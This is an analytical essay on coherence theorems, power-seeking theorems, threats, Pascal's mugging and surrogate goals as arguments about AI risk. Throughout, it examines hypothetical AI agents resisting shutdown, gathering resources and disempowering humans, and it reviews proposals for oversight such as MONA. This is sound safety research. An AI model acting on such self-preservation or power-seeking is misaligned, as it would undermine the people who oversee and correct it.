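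In a comment under his essay, Shah doubts that using world states would be enough to make the coherence argument work unless they were very coarse and recorded only the features that humans care about. Ngo arrives at the same restriction and adds that the states would also have to leave out features that extend over time. With these restrictions, he argues, the standard theorems no longer support the prediction, and it would be better to ask directly how goal-directed an agent is. Ngo later wrote that he was no longer confident in his two definitions of coherence, though he stood by the general argument.

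*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) instead makes its domain explicit. It uses a decision model without chance and assigns values only to the state at a final time T. With this domain, behaviour can conflict with a preference. Suppose an agent ends one journey in San Jose and another in Berkeley, though each time it could have ended in the other city with the same amount of money. If the final state records only the city and the money, the agent can't strictly prefer either city. But valuing only the final state already assumes that the route doesn't matter.

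A money pump can also occur within an agent's deliberation. An agent comparing three plans may replace the first with the second, the second with the third, and the third with the first, and never decide. This wastes thinking time, so any deliberating agent has a good reason to avoid circular preferences. The argument doesn't require preferences over complete world states, because the agent can compare events such as "the cup is delivered". It also doesn't restrict what the events are about, so they could include "I keep my promise".

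### Gaps in preferences

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley denies that any theorem establishes step 1, a different objection that applies even if everyone agrees on the features. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, does not prove that an agent that violates the axioms will lose anything.

Yudkowsky calls his demonstrations "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist", and thinks the real argument is Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. As Arbital describes it, the theorem assumes a set of possible worlds and a utility function on outcomes, then shows that an agent that avoids dominated strategies acts as if it started with some prior probabilities and updated them correctly. This supports using probabilities, but it can't show that the agent has a utility function, because the theorem assumes one.

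Step 1 therefore needs a separate money pump for each axiom. The example of the three cities provides one for transitivity. Completeness (being able to compare any two options) is harder to defend. Suppose a robot has no preference between saving the vase and delivering the cup. It also has no preference between delivering the cup and saving the vase with a scratch on it, though it prefers an unscratched vase to a scratched one. These are gaps in its preferences rather than cases of indifference, because if it were indifferent, the scratch wouldn't matter either. A robot willing to switch between any two options separated by a gap could go from saving the vase to delivering the cup, then to saving the scratched vase, and end up with a worse option than it started with.

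Thornley replies that the robot can follow the simple rule of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. It would then refuse the second trade without ever acting against its preferences.

One critic, who had defended money pumps in a book, objected that the robot has no reason to reject the scratched vase at the second trade, because the unscratched vase is no longer available and neither remaining option is better than the other. This is again a dispute about histories, since Thornley's rule depends on what the agent gave up earlier, while the critic holds that a rational choice depends only on what is still possible. Even if the critic is right about rationality, an AI that followed the rule would avoid the loss, which is all Thornley needs against step 1.

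Other critics thought the title was plainly wrong, since the theorems are real and bear on coherence. They also asked for an example of a powerful and useful system with incomplete preferences. Thornley answered that the name doesn't matter if the premise is false. A committee that changes course only by unanimous vote has incomplete preferences, and its trades can't leave it with something that every member likes less than what they had. Comparing every pair of options also takes computation, and an agent that fills in missing preferences hastily may create the cycles it was trying to avoid.

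### What Yudkowsky's argument assumes

In a recent forum discussion, AI safety researchers disagreed about whether Yudkowsky's argument is about future states or whole worlds. Steven Byrnes wrote that Yudkowsky and some others seem to expect superintelligent AI, at least by default, to care only about the distant future. Jeremy Gillen replied that Yudkowsky never says this. In Gillen's reading, the examples in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* first state or clearly imply what the agent cares about, as with Robert and the lives, and the essay derives consistency only after that.

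Gillen's best evidence is a passage about gambles. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. No utility function over money fits both choices. Yudkowsky turns these preferences into a money pump by letting a coin toss decide whether the first choice takes place. Before the toss, the player has a 50% chance of $1 million and pays a penny to switch to the 45% chance of $5 million. If the toss allows the first choice, the player pays another penny to switch back to the certain $1 million.

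The player could escape by adding the feeling of certainty to the outcome. Yudkowsky grants that valuing such feelings isn't mathematically improper, but he warns that the player is then treating a minute of comfort as more important than the money. He doesn't rule out preferences about the process of choosing, but he thinks they are unwise when the stakes are high.

Another participant went further and argued that Yudkowsky's utilities are over entire trajectories of the universe. The essay discusses whether humans could see an AI acting against its own goals. Byrnes argued that no observer could ever see this if the AI may value any trajectory, so the essay must rely on an unstated assumption. Gillen conceded that the essay leaves many assumptions implicit, and that he had once misread it as proving more about AI risk than it does. Byrnes qualified his claim about Yudkowsky.

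Ngo had already inferred from the three-city example that Yudkowsky could not mean histories, since the example would then show nothing. This seems to be the right reading of the example, whatever Yudkowsky believes in general. Most importantly for step 4, the two sides also agree that the theorems don't determine what an agent cares about, so the argument needs another premise.

### Where the missing premise could come from

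One source is the reason people build agents. They usually know more about the result they want than about how to get it, so they build systems that can find a way around new obstacles. Gillen argues that coherence arguments still apply to an agent that cares about many future times instead of one, and that they begin to fail only when the agent's strong preferences about its immediate actions outweigh its preferences about what happens afterward.

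Another is simplicity. Ronny Fernandez's *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's logic but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Shah's utility function is as complicated as the policy it describes, and a table listing a separate action for every possible history would not fit in the physical universe, so real agents must be much simpler. If the simplest description of a capable planner is usually a simple goal, step 4 becomes somewhat more plausible. But simple behaviour can also come from a simple rule, such as never telling a lie, or from no goal at all, as with the twitching robot, and coherence theorems don't settle which description best fits a capable AI.

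Grace argues that coherence exerts a pressure towards goals. She accepts that any behaviour fits some utility function, but denies that this makes every agent coherent. An agent with circular preferences about the cities is still inconsistent, even if someone else can write down a function that fits its travels. She identifies three sources of pressure: the agent may reform itself, its designers or a selection process may favour more consistent agents, and competitors may outdo less consistent ones.

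This claim is more modest and more plausible than step 3, but the pressure has no clear direction. As Grace acknowledges, losing money is not obviously bad to an agent that approved of every trade. Suppose an agent counts an apple as equal to $1 in some trades and to $1.10 in others. By its own standards, $1 is then as good as $1.10 and, through a long enough series of trades, as good as far larger sums. Its existing preferences don't determine which valuation it should give up. Similarly, the circling traveller could become consistent by staying at home or by deciding that it loves taxi rides.

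Defenders of the original argument reply to Shah that an AI could in principle prefer circular trades, but that training which grades later results would remove this preference. The reply is strong where training does grade later results, as when developers reward models for correct answers. But it relies on facts about training rather than on the theorems, and it applies only to what the grader measures. For example, training will discourage circular trades if it rewards money in San Francisco, but not if it rewards taxi rides.

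Training for good performance also doesn't have to produce an agent that optimises the whole world. A chess program that considers only legal moves can play far better than any human without ever trying to hack its opponent's computer. Or suppose a trading program maximises profit by any means. A developer could train a second program that gets a utility of 1 for copying the first program's trade when that trade is legal, or for making no trade when it is illegal. The second program is a consistent utility maximiser, and it gives up only the illegal profits. Its utility depends on its actions as well as on the state of the market.

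Gillen doubts that such preferences would last, because an AI that objects only to murdering people itself may build a successor without that objection, whereas an AI that wants more people to live will want its successor to share that goal. Byrnes answers that some preferences about the process would survive, such as wanting the world to keep a certain property continuously. He also uses this idea in a proposal for corrigible AI.

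In the trading example, the developer may also need two training runs instead of one, and the first program could do harm before the second exists. A method called MONA avoids the first program by rewarding only the result of the current step, plus an overseer's judgement of the action, but it can be hard for the overseer to recognise bad actions. A developer can measure profit every day, but a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal, so a developer who relies on quick feedback may end up training for profit alone.

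## Theorems about power-seeking

Coherence theorems don't determine what an agent cares about, so they can't show that it would gather resources or resist being switched off. Many AI safety researchers expect such behaviour because of instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with many different goals would find the same means useful. A robot that fetches cups and a program that proves theorems would both usually achieve more by staying switched on. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) made this idea precise in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They fixed an environment, left the agent's goal open, and counted how many goals would favour each action.

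The theorems apply to MDPs with finitely many states, each of which carries a reward, and to agents that follow an optimal policy. In the shutdown results, the agent maximises its average reward over unlimited time, so only where it finally settles matters. These models represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave.

### Counting variants

Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate the counting with the video game Pac-Man. Suppose that going left ends in death by a ghost, while going right lets the player end up with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes:

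| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

These six utility functions are permuted variants of each other, meaning that swapping which outcomes receive which numbers can turn any one into any other. Four of the six favour going right. If a variant favours the ghost, swapping the ghost's number with either the cherry's or the apple's gives a variant that favours going right. These swaps never produce the same variant twice, so at least two variants favour survival for each one that favours the ghost.

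The general rule has the same proof. If one choice keeps open n separate copies of the outcomes that another choice allows, then the first choice is at least as good as the second under at least n/(n + 1) of the permuted variants of any utility function. A "copy" is a set of outcomes that can be turned into the other set by relabelling. Ties occur, for example, with utilities of 10, 10 and 0, which have only three variants. In two of them the ghost ties with a fruit, and in the third both fruits beat the ghost. The original theorems guaranteed only half of the variants, and Turner later found the stronger rule.

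"Most" therefore has an unusual meaning in this literature. The claim applies to every utility function, and "most" refers to a count in which each variant counts once, not to a probability. Turner and colleagues note that people may be more likely to specify some variants than others, and in the discussion under *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, Turner said he took no view on which variants people will specify. The count becomes a probability only for someone who considers all variants equally likely, as in the earlier example of four states with independent utilities. They aren't equally likely if, for example, a game designer wants the player to survive and is therefore more likely to give 10 to the cherry than to the ghost.

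The "power" in the title is a separate quantity. Turner and colleagues measure the power of a state by how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the value of s under the best policy. The formula subtracts the reward for the present state because the agent can no longer influence it. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, a dead end has power 1/2, the expected value of one draw. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has power 2/3, the expected value of the better of two draws. An action that leads to more power isn't always more likely to be optimal. In one small environment, one action leads to power of 3/4 and the other to 2/3, but the second is twice as likely to be optimal because seeking power there is a detour for most reward functions.

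### Flipping pixels

Turner's best illustration of how much the domain matters is an agent that looks at a black-and-white picture through a webcam. At each step it chooses one pixel to flip. If it flips the first pixel on its first move, it "dies", meaning nothing it does afterwards changes the picture. Suppose the picture has four pixels and the agent makes 50 moves. We can compare dying with flipping the second pixel first, which leaves the agent in control for the remaining 49 moves.

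| The utility function scores | Possibilities after dying | Possibilities after surviving | Variants that favour surviving, at least weakly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation histories | 1 | 4^49, or about 3 × 10^29 | All but at most 1 in 3 × 10^29 |
| Final model states | 1 | 16 | At least 16/17 |
| Action-observation histories | 4^49 | 4^49 | No tendency either way |

The tendency to survive is overwhelming when utilities are defined over observation histories, because each sequence of flips produces a different sequence of pictures. With 10,000 pixels instead of four, there would be 10^196 histories in which the agent survives.

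In the second row, the world is an MDP whose states record the picture, the time and whether the agent is alive. Average reward then depends only on the final picture. Turner counts 16 end states in which the agent is alive, one for each pattern of four pixels, and one in which it is dead. (Strictly, an agent that must flip exactly one pixel per move can end on only eight of the patterns, which would make the fraction 8/9. Letting it skip a move restores the 16.) There are far fewer final pictures than sequences of pictures, so the guarantee is much weaker. Turner infers that a random utility function over observation histories might be far more dangerous than a random reward function over states.

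The tendency disappears when utilities are defined over action-observation histories. The dead agent still chooses pixels, and its choices are recorded even though the picture no longer changes, so both branches contain equally many histories. Pairing these histories and swapping their utilities turns every variant of the utility function that favours surviving into one that favours dying, and vice versa. Turner concludes that an agent with a random utility function of this kind would appear to twitch at random. This fits the earlier result that, for any behaviour, some utility function over histories and actions rewards it.

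This last result assumes that a dead agent still acts, which is debatable. A robot without power sends no motor commands. If its record stopped at death, like some of the histories in Wyeth and Hutter's theory, dying would leave one history and surviving would leave 4^49. The tendency would then be as strong as it is over observation histories. The pairing is more convincing for choices between two ways of staying alive. A robot that earns money and a robot that sits idle can choose from the same motor commands at every later step, so both have the same number of action-observation histories ahead of them.

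The same can be true of utilities over complete world states. Turner notes that if the world is fully observable and its dynamics are reversible, each sequence of actions leads to a different state. The final state then contains a record of everything the agent did, so a utility function over such states can reward any course of action. In that case, the counting argument gives no reason to expect the robot to earn money. Like the money pump arguments, it requires state descriptions that leave out how the agent reached the state.

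Two domains can favour opposite actions. Turner and Tadepalli consider the first move in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game with five actions: up, down, left, right and jump. If an agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward, at least four-fifths of the variants of any such reward favour something other than "down". If every first move except "down" is fatal, those variants all lead to death. If the rewards were for the agent's final situation instead, most variants would favour "down", because a living player can reach many more final situations.

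### Utilities over features

In practice, designers reward things they can describe, such as dots eaten, touchdowns scored or a solved Rubik's cube, rather than choosing a separate number for each of a trillion states. Most permuted variants of such a reward are lists of unrelated numbers that no one would write down. Turner therefore reworked the argument to apply to utilities that are weighted sums of features.

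In a small gridworld, an agent can go left or right from its starting cell and then stay in any cell it reaches. The left side has an empty cell and a cell with a triangle. The right side has an empty cell, a cell with a circle and a cell with a star. If each cell has its own reward, the three cells on the right can hold only one copy of the two on the left, so the rule guarantees that at least 1/2 of the variants favour going right. If the reward depends only on the shape under the agent, the triangle can be swapped with either the circle or the star, which gives two copies and raises the guarantee to 2/3.

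For example, suppose the three shapes have weights of 3, 1 and −2, and an empty cell is worth 0. The agent goes left only if the triangle has the weight of 3, which happens in two of the six variants. If all the weights are negative, the agent prefers an empty cell, and since there is one on each side, it is indifferent between left and right.

The guarantee of 1/2 for raw cells could be higher. If the five cells have different rewards, the best one is on the right in 3/5 of the variants. Turner conjectured that counts of this sort hold in general, but even 3/5 is less than 2/3. Features can also weaken the tendency. If the only feature is whether the agent is alive, there are just two numbers to swap, so as many variants favour death as life, even if living states outnumber dead ones by a thousand to one.

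For other features the rule gives no guarantee. Suppose the features are the agent's coordinates, with the start at (0, 0). Going left leads to (−1, 0) and then (−1, −1), and going right leads to (1, 0) and then (1, 1). A cell's utility is a weighted sum of its coordinates. With weights of −1 and −2, the cell (−1, −1) is worth 3 and both cells on the right have negative values, so the agent goes left. It still goes left if the weights are swapped, because that cell is still worth 3. With two positive weights, the agent goes right under both variants. No swap of the features turns the left side into part of the right side, so one can't say that most variants of every utility function favour the same direction.

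These examples depend on closure, which means that for each plausible utility function that favours the smaller set of outcomes, the swaps must produce other plausible utility functions that favour the larger set. Turner and Tadepalli's formal version requires n swaps that each reverse the decision, produce only allowed utility functions, and never produce the same variant twice. Every orbit (a utility function together with its permuted variants) then contains at least n times as many allowed utility functions that favour the larger set as ones that favour the smaller set.

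Suppose the owner of the cup-fetching robot would consider only three utility functions: one that rewards a delivered cup, one that rewards a delivered cup and an intact vase, and one that rewards being off when the owner has pressed the button. Swapping the utilities of individual states could turn the third into a reward for a delivered cup, a broken vase, a disconnected button and a displaced grain of dust. No owner would choose that function, so the set is not closed under such swaps and the rule doesn't apply. This doesn't make the robot safe, because the first two functions still favour staying on until the cup arrives, which one can check without any theorem.

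Turner takes the same direct approach to the strategy game *StarCraft II*. Suppose training rewards an agent for a weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end. The agent learns to gather any resource with a positive weight, which requires staying in the game, but if every weight is negative, it learns to throw its resources away and then has no reason to care whether it loses. Whether power-seeking is likely therefore depends on which weights a designer might plausibly choose.

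### Rewards and goals

These theorems treat a reward function as the agent's goal. On that assumption, Turner (2022) argued in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that an intelligent agent would very probably resist correction, because most possible goals conflict with human ones. A year later, in a note added to *The More Power At Stake*, Turner called the post's narrow technical claims correct but "practically irrelevant to alignment".

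A reward function determines how a neural network's parameters change during training. The trained network may pursue the reward, something that correlated with it, or nothing that could usefully be called a goal. Real systems also don't follow optimal policies. A theorem about which policies are optimal for R(s) therefore doesn't establish what a system trained on R(s) will do.

Turner and Tadepalli's version avoids part of this problem. It covers decision procedures with adjustable settings and requires that changing the settings can change the decision. A simple learner that tries different actions and then sticks with the one that seems best meets this requirement, although it may never find the optimal action, while a procedure that always picks the ghost does not. To apply the result to a neural network, one has to show that swapping the rewards would reliably swap what the trained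 network brings about, which depends on training and can't be established by counting the states in the environment.

Turner still thinks the theorems may be informative about utility functions that an agent uses in its own planning. These functions would be defined over the states of the agent's internal model, and the relevant swaps would be between goals that its training could have produced.

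### What counts as an outcome

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) examines the same question with a different model, finite decision trees in which utility depends only on the final outcome. An agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries over outcomes. On the simplest definition, one position gives at least as much power as another if it offers every lottery the other offers. An expected utility maximiser then never does worse in the more powerful position, whatever its goal.

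This result needs no permuted variants, and Tarsney applies it to survival. With some idealisation, the outcomes available to a surviving agent include any that its death would have brought, because the agent can do nothing. In the cup world, a robot that stays on and stands still leaves the cup and the vase just as they would be if it were off, so no utility function over those two features can favour switching off. If the outcome also records whether the robot is on, the two outcomes differ, and a utility function can favour being off.

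In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow builds this objection into a model of a superintelligent agent, Sia, who has a utility for each possible world. Gallow argues that these should be grand worlds, detailed enough to show which action Sia chose, and writes that Turner and colleagues assume small ones. For example, if Sia wants to calculate digits of π, she may prefer not to interrupt the calculation to take over the world, and a model should not exclude this preference in advance.

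Gallow then draws the number for each world independently, from distributions that are symmetric around the same average. In a single decision, any two actions are equally likely to be the better one. With three or more options, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose an action whose results are predictable. An action with one certain result has the value of a single draw, while an action with many possible results has the average value of several draws, which is less often extreme enough to be the highest. If the draws follow a normal distribution, the spread of an action's value is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of its results. That square root is 1 for a certain result, about 0.71 for two equally likely results and 0.5 for four. In one illustration with three actions, the chances of being chosen are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

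When Sia makes a series of choices, Gallow finds two more biases, towards keeping her present desires and towards actions that leave her more choices later. The second resembles Turner's result, since more plans begin by keeping options open. But such plans also tend to be less predictable, which makes Sia less likely to choose them. Gallow did not know which bias would be stronger for power-seeking plans.

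Gallow is right that an agent may care about its own actions, but drawing each world's utility independently gives such preferences far too much weight. If Sia cares only about how many digits she calculates, she must value all worlds with the same number of digits equally, however they came about. Independent draws over detailed worlds almost never produce goals like this. Turner's gridworld results suggest that a better test would draw weights for features an agent might care about, including some features of its own conduct.

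Tarsney leaves preferences about actions for later work, but suggests that they might weaken the tendency without removing it. Suppose surviving gives an agent some advantage in outcomes, and the agent is equally likely to like or dislike the act of resisting shutdown. It will resist if it likes resisting, and also if it dislikes resisting but the advantage is large enough, so it resists more than half the time. The tendency disappears in Turner's example because every action-observation history there has its own utility, so the advantage in outcomes has no separate effect.

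*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) also objects to the assumption that shutdown is one state. It replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave, where it does something harmless such as counting sheep. If there are 16 living end states and 160 in Dreamland, at least 10/11 of the variants favour Dreamland. Either designers can make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would treat Dreamland's states as much the same, in which case the number of states was never a good guide to what the agent would do.

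Turner's earlier reply, that a system's inputs determine its states, doesn't fully answer this, because a designer could actually build Dreamland. Restating the argument in terms of features works better. If the sheep don't differ in any feature the agent cares about, Dreamland counts as a single outcome and the argument supports staying out of it. But the conclusion now depends on which differences the agent cares about, which the theorem doesn't specify. A commenter on *The More Power At Stake* also worried that an agent with a detailed model of one part of the world and a rough model of the rest would find most of its options in the detailed part. Turner agreed, and had shown only that refining every part equally makes no difference.

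### Objections that apply in any domain

Changing the domain doesn't help determine how much power an agent would seek. Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of agents would pursue certain things so far that success would permanently and disastrously disempower humanity. Money is useful for most human goals, but few people would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which can seek power without wanting to destroy every rival.

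Turner and colleagues prove only that agents tend to avoid shutdown and keep options open. They conjecture that this extends to taking resources from others, and say that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. Thorstad also objects that avoiding shutdown would explain why people couldn't stop an agent that was already trying to disempower them, but not why it would try. This objection seems too strict, since an agent that wants to stay on may have a reason to disempower whoever can switch it off. But whether it would go that far depends on what else it wants and what it would lose by resisting.

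Costs also limit what one can infer from the usefulness of power. Gallow observes that being a billionaire would help with most people's plans, but most people reasonably don't try to become one, because it would take too much time and they would probably fail. Tarsney's results likewise compare positions an agent could simply choose. They imply that an agent might accept some risk to reach a more powerful position, but not how much risk.

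Tarsney also proves that some pairs of positions can't be ranked by power. Suppose there are ten outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving the others at 1/12 each. An agent that values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0 gets an expected utility of 1 from the first position and 11/12 from the second. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and nine at 0 gets 1/9 from the first and 1/4 from the second. Which position a random agent is more likely to prefer therefore depends on how common each type of agent is, even though agents are no more likely to value one outcome than another.

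The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent in Tarsney's model can do better than having absolute power, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. The theorems therefore have more predictive value for an AI with a real chance of controlling everything than for one among many rivals. This exception, however, depends on the utility function's domain. If outcomes are complete histories, an agent that has seized absolute power can't bring about a history in which it never seized it, so an agent that wants such a history has a reason not to seize power.

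Thorstad's most important objection is that the existence of a permuted variant doesn't show that it is likely. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. The swapped variant values robbing her at 1 and helping her at −100, but the person couldn't necessarily have turned out that way easily. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of variants that favour crime without making the person any more likely to commit a crime. The objection applies equally to states, features and histories, because it concerns how likely each variant is. Closure doesn't answer it, because a set of plausible goals may include all the swapped variants even if training almost never produces them.

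Tarsney's defence of instrumental convergence is compatible with this objection. It assumes ignorance of the agent's goals, and Tarsney does not claim that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random. If they were, even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be alarming. Thorstad expects training to do much better than chance, partly because language models already understand human morality well. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that the model recognised the problem, but weak evidence about what a more capable system would do if it had the chance to act.

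## Threats aimed at what an agent values

Someone who knows what an agent values can exploit it even if its preferences are perfectly consistent. A threat is a commitment to bring about something the target wants to avoid unless the target does what the threatener wants. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) gives the example of Alice, who announces that she will spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Alice has no other use for the advertisements, so if Bob refuses and she carries out the threat, both are worse off.

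Suppose that complying costs the target c, the harm would cost it L, and refusing raises the probability of the harm by p. A target that maximises expected utility, and ignores the effect on future threats, gives in if

p × L > c

For a threat to work, the target's utility function must cover both the threatened harm and what the target would lose by complying. The threatener must also expect the target to care about the harm, or she has no reason to make the threat.

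### One threat, three targets

Suppose an AI system manages a company's money. Someone demands $100 and threatens to injure ten people in a distant town if the system refuses. The system will never receive any news of these people, and it thinks that refusing makes the injuries more likely by one percentage point. Here is how three versions of the system might respond:

| The utility function scores | Expected loss from refusing | Response | A threat that could still move it |
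|---|---|---|---|
| Complete world states, with the ten injuries counting as a loss of $20,000 | $200 | Pays | Any harm it disvalues, seen or unseen |
| Its own observations: the balance on its screen and the news it reads | $0 | Refuses | Sending it false reports of injuries |
| Two features: the company's money and whether its bills are paid | $0 | Refuses | Blocking the payment of bills |

The observation-based version is immune to threats against people it can't see because it places no value on them. For the same reason, it would not spend $1 to prevent an accident in the town and would be indifferent to causing one. It is also vulnerable to threats of false reports, which take almost no effort to carry out and are as bad for it as true ones. The feature-based version ignores injuries even when it sees them.

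The third version would also pay if "number of people injured" were added to its list of features with the same weight. The first version is therefore vulnerable because it gives weight to injuries, not because its world states are complete. An agent with a utility function over complete states would refuse to pay if that function gave injuries no weight. An agent with a utility function over observations can also be vulnerable, because a designer could give a low score to any record in which a threat is followed by an unchanged bank balance.

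### Pascal's mugging

The threatener in this example needed a one per cent chance of being believed. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) describes a threat with a minuscule chance and enormous stakes. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if he is refused. In this notation, 3^3 is 27, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3, which has one arrow fewer than the stranger's number, is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below.

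Yudkowsky worried about an AI that judges hypotheses by their simplicity, halving the probability for each extra bit needed to describe them. Suppose an extra arrow (^) takes ten bits. Going from 3^3 to 3^^3 victims then divides the probability by 1,024 but multiplies the number of victims by about 280 billion. Expected deaths therefore rise by a factor of about 280 million, and the stranger can always add another arrow.

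*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) turns the threat into an offer. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him tomorrow. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger is honest at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the wallet's contents. On average, Pascal would get back twice what he gave. He replies that he is much less likely to receive such a large sum. This reply works if his probability falls fast enough as the promised sum grows. If he gave a promise of N wallets a probability of 1/(2N), every promise would be worth half a wallet and he should refuse them all.

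The mugger then claims magical powers, and Pascal mistakenly gives a single probability, 1 in 10 quadrillion (10^16), that the mugger can and will keep any promise, "however extravagantly generous". Pascal values his wallet at one happy day. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days, which are worth 10^18 / 10^16 = 100 days in expectation, so Pascal hands over his wallet for an expected net gain of 99 days.

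A commenter under Yudkowsky's post objected that paying might just as easily cause the deaths as prevent them. This objection works only if the two probabilities are almost exactly equal. With 10^18 days at stake, a difference of 1 in 10^17 between them still amounts to an expected ten days.

Bostrom's version of Pascal's mugging doesn't depend on utilities over complete world states, because Pascal's utility counts a single feature, his own happy days, and he would experience all of them. Yudkowsky's version requires a target that cares about people it will never observe. So does Balfour's version in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, where the mugger appeals to humanity's long-term potential. An agent that cared only about its own observations could ignore both of these muggers and still lose its wallet to Bostrom's. A policy of ignoring blackmail would also leave the agent open to Bostrom's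 mugger, who makes an offer. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* (2010) points out that such a policy handles the threat but not the offer.

Pascal needs a limit on his utility. If nothing could be worth more to him than a million happy days, the expected value of the mugger's promise would be at most 10^6 / 10^16 days, or one ten-billionth of a day. However, an agent close to its limit hardly distinguishes between very good outcomes. If the limit applies to lives saved, saving a billion people may count for little more than saving a million.

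### De Blanc's theorem

An agent with unbounded utility can get into trouble without meeting a mugger, because it can think of the mugger's hypotheses itself. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proves this for an agent that knows its environment only through inputs and outputs. The agent sends the environment a whole number and gets one back. Its utility depends only on the number it gets back, so the theorem involves no description of the world at all. It has three conditions:

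- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable rule for the environment that fits the finitely many results it has seen.
- These probabilities don't shrink too fast: a positive computable function of each rule's place in a list of programs must stay below them. The probabilities themselves need not be computable.
- The utility function is unbounded in a way that a program can track. Its size, ignoring the sign, must never fall below some computable function that has no upper limit.

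The sum that defines expected utility then fails to converge for any input the agent hasn't yet tried. Suppose the hypotheses have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and predict utilities of 2, −4, 8 and so on. The terms of the sum are 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, so the running total alternates between 1 and 0 forever. If all the utilities were positive, the total would grow without limit.

The proof shows that such hypotheses always exist. Let B(x) be the largest output that any of the first x programs gives for the untried input, leaving out programs that never finish. B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. For each of these outputs, de Blanc constructs a rule that agrees with all past results and then returns a number whose utility has an absolute value at least as large as the output. The rules' probabilities can shrink only about as fast as a computable function, so infinitely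 often the product of probability and utility has an absolute value of at least 1. A sum with infinitely many such terms can't converge.

On these assumptions, the expected utilities of a computable utility function converge if and only if the function is bounded. An unbounded utility function therefore causes the problem even if it isn't defined over complete worlds. A function that is defined over complete worlds avoids the problem if its values stay between 0 and 1, because their average is then always finite.

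De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the argument to an agent that acts repeatedly and has a utility function over infinite sequences of perceptions. If a program can find perceptions that guarantee ever higher utilities, the expected utility of every policy is either undefined or infinite. If there are also guaranteed losses of every size, the expected utility is undefined. De Blanc calls defining utility over perceptions perhaps the most philosophically questionable assumption in the paper, and compares it to caring about one's perception of one's family instead of the family itself. The result doesn't apply directly to utilities that perceptions fail to determine, though de Blanc thinks it may generalise to some of them.

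Some uncomputable utility functions are exceptions. If the utility of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that produces it, utility is unbounded but every policy has a finite expected utility. An agent could also restore convergence by considering only finitely many hypotheses, but that wouldn't stop Bostrom's mugger, who needs just one hypothesis and a large enough finite reward. De Blanc suggests that the simplest remedy may be a bounded utility function.

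### Surrogate goals

Bounding utility doesn't help against ordinary threats such as Alice's. One could commit Bob's AI agent never to give in, but a threatener who doesn't believe this, or wants to discourage such commitments, may carry out the threat anyway. A surrogate goal is meant to make carried-out threats harmless. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann named it in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017).

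Baumann imagines an agent that wants money but cares even more about survival. The agent adds a term V to its utility function U, so that it also cares strongly about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm in diameter. Someone who would have threatened to kill the agent can now threaten to make the sphere instead. The agent may still hand over its money, but if it refuses, the worst result is a useless sphere.

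In Bob's case, the surrogate could be burning money. His agent treats a threat to burn $100 just as it would treat a threat to spend $100 on negative advertisements. Suppose that Bob loses 10 if his agent gives in and 100 if the advertisements run, that his agent gives in 60% of the time, and that Alice always carries out her threat if it refuses. Bob's expected loss is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 100 = 46 if Alice threatens to run advertisements, and 0.6 × 10 = 6 if she threatens to burn money. Alice succeeds just as often with either threat and spends just as much when she fails, so she has no reason to object.

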